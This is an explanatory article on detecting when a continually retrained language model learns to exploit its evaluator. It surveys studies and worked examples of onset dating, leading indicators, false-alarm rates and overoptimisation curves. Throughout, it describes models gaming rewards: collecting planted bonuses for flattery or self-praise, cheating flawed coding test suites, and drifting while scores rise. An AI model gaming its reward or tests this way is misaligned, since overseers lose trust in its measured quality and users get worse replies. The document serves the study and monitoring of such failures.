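# Early warning signs that a continually retrained model is learning to exploit its evaluator

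## How retraining against an evaluator goes wrong

A language model assigns probabilities to possible replies. After the first training, developers commonly have the model write replies, then score those replies and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies that run chat products repeat this for months or years, using conversations with the current version to train the next. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The evaluator is whatever produces the score: an automated judge, a test suite, processed user feedback, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure on every reply.

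Every evaluator makes mistakes, and training raises the probability of whatever scores well, including outputs that the evaluator overrates. Evaluator exploitation means that the proxy reward rises through those mistakes while true quality stalls or falls. Most papers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an over-optimised model has become better at earning the score, and that the fault lies in the score. Fresh prompts are therefore no protection if the same evaluator marks them. Quality often improves for a while before it declines, so a bad run can look like a good one at first.

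### One retraining cycle

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such a cycle. It describes how the company took the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

Meta releases a version of the model and logs its conversations. There are far too many to train on, so a pipeline removes private and unsafe material, drops near-duplicates and samples the rest to fixed proportions. At least a tenth of the sample must be opening turns, and no single character may supply more than 3%. Trained annotators then read a conversation and rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. Meta also records user behavior, such as whether users write again within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up.

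The team trains new reward models on the rankings and uses them to help choose the policy's next training data. Models from Meta's pool write several candidate replies to a real user message, and the best one enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. The team trains the policy to imitate these replies and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes its own replies and each update makes those that scored better than the others more likely.

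The team then runs the new version on standard benchmarks, compares it with the previous version, and counts style features such as emoji and lists. The last check is an A/B test. Typically, a random tenth of users get the new version and another tenth stay on the current one, and after a week the team compares how many people engaged and how much. Conversations with the new version then start to feed the next round of retraining.

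Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that links scores to paired comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scored response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. A score of 2.4 therefore means little by itself and can't be meaningfully compared with a 2.1 from another reward model.

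Developers can use KL divergence to measure how far training has moved the policy. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time before training and nine times in ten afterwards. The divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Unchanged probabilities give zero. A shift to nine "no" answers in ten would also give 0.37, whichever answer is right, because the divergence measures the size of the change and not whether the answers improved. Over a long reply, the contributions of single words add up, and the total passes 200 in simulations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Training usually subtracts a small multiple of this divergence from the reward,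 which keeps the policy near its starting point.

### What counts as exploitation

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split an automated judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is the part of the judge's score that comes from features it shouldn't reward, such as length or flattery. Noise is random error that averages out over many replies. The model is exploiting the judge when average bias grows over training but average true quality does not.

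In ordinary training nobody can separate an evaluator's bias from the rest of its score, so the team added a bias of known size. One judge scored replies against a list of criteria. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise in the reply. The training reward was the first judge's score plus half a point whenever the feature appeared. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of four such features on two datasets. In six of the eight combinations, the total reward rose while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. This did not happen in the other two, probably because the model produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. A biased evaluator therefore makes exploitation possible but does not guarantee it within a given number of steps.

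On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with grading criteria, the untrained model scored 42.8. Its score rose to 47.4 after training without a planted bias and fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The run with a bonus for certain words is harder to classify because it ended at 44.4, above the untrained model but well below the run without a planted bias. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which hacking requires lower true reward than the reference policy had.

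Under the stricter definition, a policy counts as hacking only once its true quality has dropped below that of the model it started from. The word-bonus run would not count, although it lost about two thirds of the available gain. The trend in the decomposition is the better definition for early warning, because the stricter one is met only after all the gain has been lost.

### Failures that resemble it

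Some runs fail without score and quality diverging. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's catalogue of failures in small-scale training, describes runs in which the replies to a prompt become identical and the policy settles into one degenerate habit. Score and quality then fall together. Runs can also stagnate because the training method compares several attempts at the same prompt, and if all of them pass or all fail, the update is zero. Choosing better prompts fixes this kind of stagnation, which is not a reason to distrust the evaluator.

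A formatting fault can look almost exactly like exploitation. If training and testing wrap the prompt in different templates, the reward rises while the test result falls. Verma says the fault can be recognized by malformed replies that are common in testing but absent in training, a discrepancy present from the first step.

Two judges may also disagree because one is stricter, and they will then differ on the first model, before any training against either. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore counts a type of error as exploited only when the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted by the judge is at least five percentage points above its step 0 level at two evaluations in a row. Agreement between judges can also mislead. Some of the exploiting models trained by Wang and colleagues lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, perhaps because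 that judge also gave higher scores for the same features.

Finally, users may start making different requests. A policy that earns 0.9 on easy requests and 0.5 on hard ones averages 0.82 when 80% of requests are easy and 0.70 when half are, even though the policy has not changed. Scoring old and new versions on an anchor set, a fixed collection of prompts with trusted judgments, distinguishes a change in the policy from a change in the requests.

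### What repetition adds

In a single training run the prompts, the evaluator and the starting model usually stay put. Across releases all of them move.

The policy shapes its own next training data, because users respond to what it wrote. At every update, Nie and colleagues rebuild part of the training set from recent traffic, choosing prompts on which the reward model gave low or widely varying scores. Users who dislike the policy's new style may also leave, so later data will lack their objections.

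The evaluator also becomes less accurate as the policy changes, because the reward model was trained on outputs from an earlier policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that more data from the old policy does not eliminate this error. Retraining the reward model every few updates, with weights that correct for the shift, improved results in the paper's summarisation and chat experiments. But the retrained model's scores may have a different zero point, so a higher average after the switch does not necessarily mean that the policy has improved.

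It is unclear whether repeated retraining reduces exploitation or entrenches it. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. When they pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time, the gap between proxy and reference narrowed, with diminishing gains after the third round. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy did not recover from early exploitation. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that policy and evaluator can settle on shared blind spots. The two views are compatible because the simulated annotator's labels stayed as good in round four as in round one, while real users who enjoy flattery will keep approving of it, and fresh data from them will not correct the evaluator.

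The baseline also moves. Meta's team computes KL divergence from a running average of earlier checkpoints and tests each release against the previous one. A policy can stay close to a moving baseline at every step and still drift far from the original model. If each of eight releases loses 1% of true quality, too little for a one-week test to detect, the eighth is nearly 8% worse than the original.

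### Selection as an unstated reward

A company can end up with an evaluator without building one. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, studied what happens when people keep the outputs that work and the next model learns to imitate them. They gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, 1,000 puzzles in each of three domains, including stacking blocks into a target arrangement. A program checked every plan and discarded the failures. When several generations of the model had solved the same puzzle, the team kept only the shortest plan. They trained the next generation on the remaining plans, and did this five times.

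In the block puzzles, training on 356 filtered outputs raised the number solved from 52 to 154. Training on 4,017 unfiltered outputs reached only 79, so most of the improvement came from the filtering.

Retraining a model to imitate its own valid outputs is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a basic method in the field, raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, the invalid outputs contribute nothing, and the REINFORCE update equals the update for imitating the valid ones multiplied by their share of the sample. The two updates therefore differ only in step size. Outputs from earlier generations are weighted to correct for the fact that an older model produced them.

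The rule that decides which conversations enter the training set acts as a reward, even if nobody defined it as one. In a product, the rule might be a thumbs-up, or the fact that a user copied the answer into a public document. The planning study shows that this selection puts pressure on the model, but it does not demonstrate exploitation. Its checker made no mistakes, and even the extra preference for short plans produced no clear difference when the team compared different generations' plans for the same puzzle. The harm from this pressure depends on what the rule favours by accident.

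Theory suggests that repeated retraining can turn a small, accidental bias in the evaluator into a large change in the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model retrained only on outputs that users pick from several candidates, with Bradley-Terry probabilities. With very many candidates per choice, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r), where r is its reward to the user, and then rescales the probabilities. After t rounds, the result equals RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round. If two replies are equally good but one earns an extra 0.1 in reward because it flatters users, one round raises its odds over the other by about 10%, and thirty rounds raise them twentyfold. Fewer candidates per choice slow this drift, and mixing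 in data from a fixed source keeps it bounded. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) derives the same multiplicative boost for users with differing tastes.

Training can reinforce an unwanted trait even when the reward is entirely correct. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in testing, because following suggestions had coincided with reward often enough during training. The evaluator scored every training prompt correctly, so comparing its scores with the truth on those prompts would have revealed no errors.

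### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

An indicator is leading if it moves before quality falls, coincident if it moves with the fall, and lagging if it moves afterwards. Suppose a team records the following for a customer-support assistant (the numbers are invented):

| Release | Evaluator's score | Replies that praise the user | Blind human rating | Monthly cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
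| 1 | 0.60 | 4% | 70 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 5% | 72 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 11% | 73 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 19% | 73 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 30% | 66 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 41% | 60 | 2.9% |

The human rating, which the team keeps out of training, is the reference measure of quality. It stalls at release 4 while the evaluator's score keeps rising, which marks the onset of exploitation, and it falls at release 5. An alarm set at 10% for praise gives earlier warning, going off at release 3, one release before the onset and two before the fall. Cancellations lag the fall by one release. The evaluator's score rises throughout, so it doesn't distinguish exploitation from real improvement.

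One such history is weak evidence that praise works as a warning sign, because praise might also pass 10% in a healthy product whose users have lately been doing well. The alarm's false-alarm rate, the share of healthy releases on which it fires, matters as much as its lead time. The delay in collecting a measure also matters. If blind ratings take three weeks to collect and releases come every two weeks, the bad rating for release 5 arrives after release 6 has shipped, so a coincident measure is no more useful to the team than a lagging one.

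## Testing whether an indicator gives early warning

In the invented history of the support assistant, praise passed 10% two releases before quality fell. This is weak evidence of early warning, because whoever chose the 10% threshold had already seen the whole table, and almost any quantity that drifts during training passes some threshold before quality falls. Before trusting an indicator, a team needs to date the onset without using the indicator, measure the lead time against that date, and measure the false-alarm rate on healthy runs. It then needs to repeat the test on runs unlike those it used to set the alarm.

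### What a fair test requires

If the indicator is used to define the onset of exploitation, the two will agree even if the indicator is useless. Even when onset is measured separately, the threshold is partly a convention. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) dates onset from the first training step at which half of the policy's attempts exploit the evaluator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) uses a quarter, at two evaluations in a row. The choice affects an indicator's measured lead time. In one run discussed below, an unwanted habit spread quickly, from 20% to 60% of replies in 18 steps. Moving the onset threshold from 20% to 60% would add 18 steps to every indicator's lead time without making the warning arrive any sooner.

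Beigi and colleagues report a lead time of about 40 steps. They trained a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, against a flawed test suite with three known loopholes. At intervals they showed the model a fixed set of cheating programs, which pass the flawed tests but fail the complete ones, and asked whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how it got past them. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and the indicator is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4. The indicator rose above 0.35 near step 124, and the onset of exploitation came near step 164.

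The indicator also helped predict later cheating beyond what the current rate of cheating showed. Among checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, those with low indicator values cheated on 5% of tasks 20 steps later, while those with high values cheated on 37%. The team calls the 0.35 threshold descriptive and says that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. Because the threshold was chosen from the curves of finished runs, it still needs to be tested on new ones.

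The indicator may also fire when nothing is wrong. From about step 180, the team continued training one copy of the model on the complete tests. Cheating fell from 40% of attempts to 3%, but the indicator stayed near 0.73, twice the alarm level. When the team restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time. The alarm was therefore false as a sign of current cheating, but it correctly signaled that cheating could easily return, which matters to a team that keeps changing its evaluator.

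An indicator's false-alarm rate can only be measured on healthy runs, and most experiments contain few of them. If an indicator raises no alarm in two healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, because an indicator with that rate would raise no alarm in either run about one time in twenty. Lowering that upper bound to 5% takes 59 healthy runs without an alarm. A company that ships a release every two weeks would need more than two years to collect them, even if every release were healthy.

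Onset dates also vary between runs with identical settings, because the policy samples its replies at random and may find an exploit early or late. Deng and colleagues trained small models on programming problems 325 times, using 33 training recipes. When they used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset of five others, the estimate was off by 24% on average. How often a policy exploited the tests before training did not reliably predict onset either, since some policies that did so more often took longer to reach it.

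In one of the harder tests in this literature, the same team fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast the onset of exploitation in a 4-billion-parameter model, under eight recipes outside the fitting data. For every programming problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the policy solves it, exploits the tests or does something else. It draws a batch of outcomes, adjusts the probabilities on all problems by a rule fitted to the ten runs, and repeats. The team ran a hundred simulations per recipe, and the median forecast differed from the actual onset by 11% on average. Because the forecast is made before training starts, it can help a team choose between recipes but can't serve as an alarm during a run. The test also kept the same problems and loophole, so it doesn't show how well the simulator would forecast an exploit that nobody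 had labelled.

### Dated onsets in runs with a planted bias

The planted-bias experiments by Wang and colleagues show when exploitation began in open-ended writing, where no test suite can identify the exploit. In their environment, CHERRL, the training reward is one judge's score plus half a point whenever a second judge finds the planted feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used prompts from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

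They define onset as the first training step at which two measures, each smoothed over five steps, both reach set thresholds. The first is the average gap between the full training reward and the first judge's score. The second is the share of replies with a reward of at least 0.99 that show the feature, which they detect with fixed text patterns.

Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the team tried twelve pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They used the most frequent onset across the pairs as the official onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

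| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

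The two settings without exploitation were warm closing phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench.

Both parts of the rule measure how common the feature is, and neither measures whether quality has stalled. The first judge's score cancels out of the gap, leaving half the share of replies with the feature, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of replies have it and 0.12 means 24%. Wang and colleagues plot the first judge's score separately, and it levels off or falls in all six runs. But a lead time measured against these onsets is the time until the policy learns to collect the bonus, and quality may start to suffer before or after that. An indicator that counts the same phrases can't be tested against these onsets, because they are defined by that count.

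Five authors also labelled 120 replies without knowing which stage of training each came from. At least four of the five agreed on 101 of them, so people can recognize these features consistently. CHERRL is weaker on false alarms because Wang and colleagues scored their log-reading detection agent only on the six runs with exploitation, so its results include no false-alarm rate.

### A forecast from the first 60 steps

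The last column of the table, the odds ratio, is a possible predictor. It is the odds that a reply has the feature among replies that complete the task, divided by the same odds among replies that fail. If 20% of successful replies and 10% of failed ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. Wang and colleagues compute it from the first 60 training steps, before any onset, and count a reply as successful if the first judge scores it above 0.5. They argue that a feature with a high ratio often appears in good replies, so training reinforces it along with the good work, and the policy then produces it often enough to encounter the bonus.

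In the table, runs with lower ratios tend to have later onsets (rank correlation −0.83). But with only six runs, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 6% of the time.

The team then repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the setting with the higher ratio had the later onset, although the team reports that a higher ratio meant an earlier onset throughout. With the 0.3 bonus, for example, the word feature on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format feature on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), but its onset came earlier (step 133 against step 316). When the team computed the ratio from the first 30 steps, it gave the wrong order for all three bonus sizes.

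The ratio is also awkward to use outside an experiment. It requires a list of suspected features and a trusted measure of success, and the 60-step window ends only eight steps before the earliest onset. At best, it could help a team decide which features to count first.

### How quickly a shortcut spreads

Once a policy has found a bonus, a team may have little time to react. In the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, the share of replies containing them reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. A team that evaluated every 25 steps could see a share below 20% at one evaluation and above 60% at the next. A smaller bonus delayed the rise more than it slowed it. With a bonus of 1.0, the share reached 20% at step 80 and took another 20 steps to reach 60%. With a bonus of 0.3, it reached 20% at step 139 and took another 29 steps to reach 60%.

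With the format bonus on VerInstruct, by contrast, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the format was hard for the model to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. If that explanation is right, exploits the model can already produce on request, such as flattery and stock phrases, leave the least time for a warning.

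A product team may examine only the finished model of each release, so the whole rise in exploitation can happen between two examinations. To get useful warning, the team then needs to check the model during training or use an indicator that changes while exploitation is still rare.

### Forecasting which prompts will go wrong next

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, looked for such indicators at the level of single prompts, using policies about the size of GPT-2. Abahana compared neighbouring checkpoints' replies to 64 prompts, which gave 1,920 transitions. A transition counted as exploitation if the reward model's score rose while the score from an outside judge, a Claude model, fell. This happened in 127 transitions (6.6%).

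Abahana fitted a logistic regression to 70% of the transitions and tested it on the rest. The regression used only measurements taken before each transition, such as the reward, the scores from two judges, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, reply length and repetition. The AUC was 0.821. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of exploitation receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen healthy case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

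The counts behind that result are less impressive. The test set held about 576 transitions, of which about 38 were exploitation. The regression caught 30 of them (a recall of 0.789) but also raised about 150 false alarms, so only one alarm in six was right (a precision of 0.167). Its false-alarm rate was 28%. It still did better than chance, since 180 transitions picked at random would have included about 12 of the 38. Abahana recommends using it to decide which prompts deserve a resource-intensive check, and the counts don't justify relying on it for more than that.

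A second model, a random forest, had almost the same AUC (0.813) but caught only four of the 38, with about 13 false alarms. AUC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, so it doesn't measure how well an alarm will perform at the threshold a team has chosen.

Even these results are probably inflated. Abahana split the transitions at random, so replies to the same prompt from the same training run ended up in both the training and test sets. Since 38 of the 64 prompts showed exploitation more than once, the regression could do well by learning the typical scores and lengths for those prompts. A fairer split would hold out whole prompts and whole training runs, as Abahana acknowledges.

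A quarter of the data (512 transitions) also makes the task easier, because it comes from reference settings with no reinforcement learning and no exploitation. If the regression ranked all of those transitions correctly, its AUC on the rest would be only about 0.75.

The label also causes a problem because it defines exploitation as a fall in the outside judge's score together with a rise in the reward. The judge's previous score had the most weight in the forecast, and a higher score made exploitation seem more likely. A low previous reward also raised the forecast. Chance alone would produce this pattern. The judge scored each reply once, and an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one, just as an unusually low reward tends to be followed by a higher one. Some of the forecast may therefore be regression to the mean. The team running such a test could score every earlier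 reply twice, using one score for the forecast and the other for the label.

Abahana's comparison of individual prompts with averages is useful for monitoring, but it calls for similar caution. In 3 of 12 training settings, the average scores never showed exploitation although individual prompts did. One of these settings had 12 cases in 128 transitions, another had 19 in 256, and the third had only one case. Averages can hide damage because gains on most prompts offset losses on a few. But in the setting with 19 cases, the reward fell while the judge's score rose in another 19 transitions. Over the whole study, there were 127 cases and 122 of these opposite movements. Noise in the scores would produce roughly equal numbers, so a prompt-level count is hard to interpret without the count of opposite movements.

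### Whether onset is gradual or abrupt

An indicator that works by following a trend will fail if exploitation begins suddenly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) raised this concern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained small controllers for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, using nine flawed rewards. As the models grew larger, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and four of these falls were sudden shifts that they called phase transitions.

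In one traffic task, the reward was the average speed of the cars, although the aim was to keep journey times short. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but kept that car from continuing its journey.

Each point in these comparisons is a separate model of a different size. The comparisons show that behavior can change abruptly between a smaller model and a larger one, but not whether it does so within a single training run. When repeated retraining moves to a larger base model, a clean record with the old model is therefore weak evidence about the new one.

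Pan and colleagues also tested simple detectors that measure how far a policy's actions lie from those of a trusted policy. One detector had an AUC of 0.89 on a traffic task but 0.45, worse than guessing, on the epidemic task. Another had an AUC of 0.88 on the epidemic task but only 0.57 on a different traffic task. A team that had tested either detector on only one task could have misjudged how well it works on others.

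CHERRL contains both kinds of onset within single runs. The estimated onset of the word habit on HealthBench varies by at most four steps across the twelve threshold pairs, while that of the format habit varies by 142 steps.

Even the sharp rises may be less sudden than they look. In the HealthBench run with the 0.5-point word bonus, the odds of a reply containing the rewarded words were 0.25 at step 93, 0.67 at step 103 and 1.5 at step 111. The odds grew by a factor of about 1.10 per step throughout. The theory of repeated selection predicts this constant growth factor, and the growth looks like a jump only when charted as a percentage of replies. Growth was equally steady with the 1.0 bonus but slowed with the 0.3 bonus.

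If the same rate had held earlier in the run, the share would have been about 5% at step 77 and 1% at step 61. This is an extrapolation from three points, but it suggests that counting a suspected feature while it is rare could give a few dozen steps of warning. The sample must be large enough, though, because when 1% of replies have the feature, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no replies with it.

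### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that don't require knowing what will go wrong. A stable system recovers from small disturbances. As some systems approach a tipping point, recovery takes longer, an effect known as critical slowing down. A simple model shows what this does to the data. Let x be the distance from the stable state, and suppose that

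x(next) = φ × x(now) + noise.

Recovery is faster when φ is smaller. The correlation between successive values, called lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ, and the variance of x equals the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ². When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of x rises from 1.3 to 5.3 times that of the noise. Rising autocorrelation and variance are therefore the standard warning signs.

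*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It covers 20 histories, one for each combination of four ways of rewarding a model and five levels of problem difficulty. For each history, Chauhan tracks the rate of exploitation, removes the trend, computes the autocorrelation in a sliding window and raises an alarm when the autocorrelation passes 0.7. Chauhan reports no false alarms and a warning 700 to 2,800 steps ahead.

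The tables imply eight onsets and 12 histories without an onset. The alarm caught six of the eight onsets and did not go off in any of the 12 other histories. Having no false alarms in 12 histories is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22%, and the uncertainty is larger if the five difficulty levels come from the same training run, as seems likely. The alarm missed two of the three onsets that occurred when the reward depended only on the final answer, which was the method with the earliest onsets.

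A more basic weakness is that the indicator is the autocorrelation of the exploitation rate itself, so only a team that can already measure exploitation can use it. Such a team could set an alarm on the rate, and Chauhan does not compare the indicator with such an alarm. If the rate climbs along a curve, the data can also stay on one side of the fitted trend for long stretches, which raises the autocorrelation even if recovery has not slowed.

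Chauhan also does not explain where the 10,000-step histories come from. The training runs in the report last only 50 or 3,000 steps. Chauhan does not say what rate of exploitation counts as onset, either. The claim is worth testing on runs with independently dated onsets, but it is not yet a basis for an alarm.

The theory applies only to some kinds of change. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that slowing down may be weak or absent when noise or a rapid change in conditions causes the transition. A lucky early discovery of an exploit resembles a transition caused by noise, and a new evaluator or base model resembles a rapid change in conditions. Whether a warning appears also depends on which variable is measured. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyzes a system with a position and a velocity, and finds that the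 autocorrelation of the velocity settles at a fixed value near the tipping point and gives no sign of slowing. False alarms are possible too. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs and never tip.

Studying only systems that collapsed makes early warning signs look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population under constant conditions, so that it could die out only by chance. It died out in 266 simulations. The data from just before these collapses tended to show rising variance and autocorrelation, even though no tipping point was approaching. A population that dies out by chance must first take many steps in the same direction, which resembles the slow recovery seen near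 a tipping point.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to reason that, because the evidence would be unlikely if the suspect were innocent, the suspect is unlikely to be innocent. Suppose an indicator rises in 80% of releases that exploit the evaluator and in 20% of healthy ones, and that 5 releases in 100 exploit it. The indicator then rises in 4 bad releases and 19 healthy ones, so only 17% of the releases in which it rises are bad. Someone who examined only the five bad releases would see it rise in four and conclude that it works very well. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with repeated runs avoid this bias, provided that the analysis includes the runs in which nothing happened. Ecologists studying lakes can rarely run such experiments, but developers can do so by training a small model many times.

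Early warning signs are also hard to detect in short histories, even when a system really is approaching a tipping point. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the same two authors fitted a stable model and a deteriorating one to each of three data sets, then simulated 500 histories from each model. An alarm based on rising variance, set to give false alarms in 5% of stable histories, caught 25% of the deteriorating ones for a simulated population with 40 observations. It caught only about 5% for a water-flea experiment with 16 observations and an ice-core record with 121, which is no better than chance. Catching 90% meant accepting false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of stable histories, respectively. At the original 5% false-alarm rate, a test that compared how well the two models fitted the data caught every deteriorating ice-core history and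 34% of the water-flea ones. Meta's character model has 15 recorded versions, so it would supply about as many data points as the water-flea experiment.

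## Comparing the training reward with independent quality checks

The most direct way to look for exploitation is to compare the evaluator's score with a reference measure. The main advantage of this comparison over counting suspicious phrases is that nobody has to guess what the exploit will look like. However, it requires a second judgment on every sampled reply, and it takes work to find a reference whose mistakes differ from the evaluator's.

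### The shape of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted this comparison as a curve. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold reward.

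They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning (RL), updates change the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R is the gain in gold reward, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when tested up to n = 60,000.

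Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, and that the proxy score rises by one point per unit of d. (Gao and colleagues found proxy scores roughly linear in d, though a straight line did not fit them well.) For best-of-n, this gives:

| d | KL | n | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain per extra proxy point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
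| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.60 | −0.4 |

Quality peaks at d = 2, when the proxy chooses among about 147 replies. The slope of the reference against the proxy (last column) has already halved at d = 1, when the proxy chooses among about six. The slope is therefore an earlier warning sign than the level of quality, which starts to fall only after the best policy has passed.

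The slowdown is also easier to detect than the start of the fall. Suppose a team scores 500 fresh replies at each checkpoint and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. Gold reward rises by 0.35 between d = 0 and d = 0.5 but by 0.15 between d = 1 and d = 1.5, a difference of 2.2 standard errors. The fall from 0.80 to 0.75 after the peak is 0.8 standard errors, so most teams would miss it.

A low slope is harmless if it stays constant. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra proxy point brings

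variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

points of quality. Noise with a quarter of the variance of quality gives 0.8, however hard the team optimises. Under these assumptions quality never falls, but the gap between proxy and reference widens forever. A widening gap is thus weak evidence of exploitation, while a declining slope shows that the evaluator's errors are getting worse as the policy moves.

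With RL, the slope declines more gradually, by about 0.7β each time d doubles, and quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, which is another reason to measure the slope against the proxy rather than against KL or training steps.

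### What newer training runs add

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so there is no proxy score to watch. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation models with three such methods and used GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Quality rose and then fell as before, and the RL formula fitted this pattern well. Under the loosest KL limits, the model was often best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The training loss and the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs hardly tracked quality, so without an outside reference, a team using these methods has little evidence of whether quality is falling.

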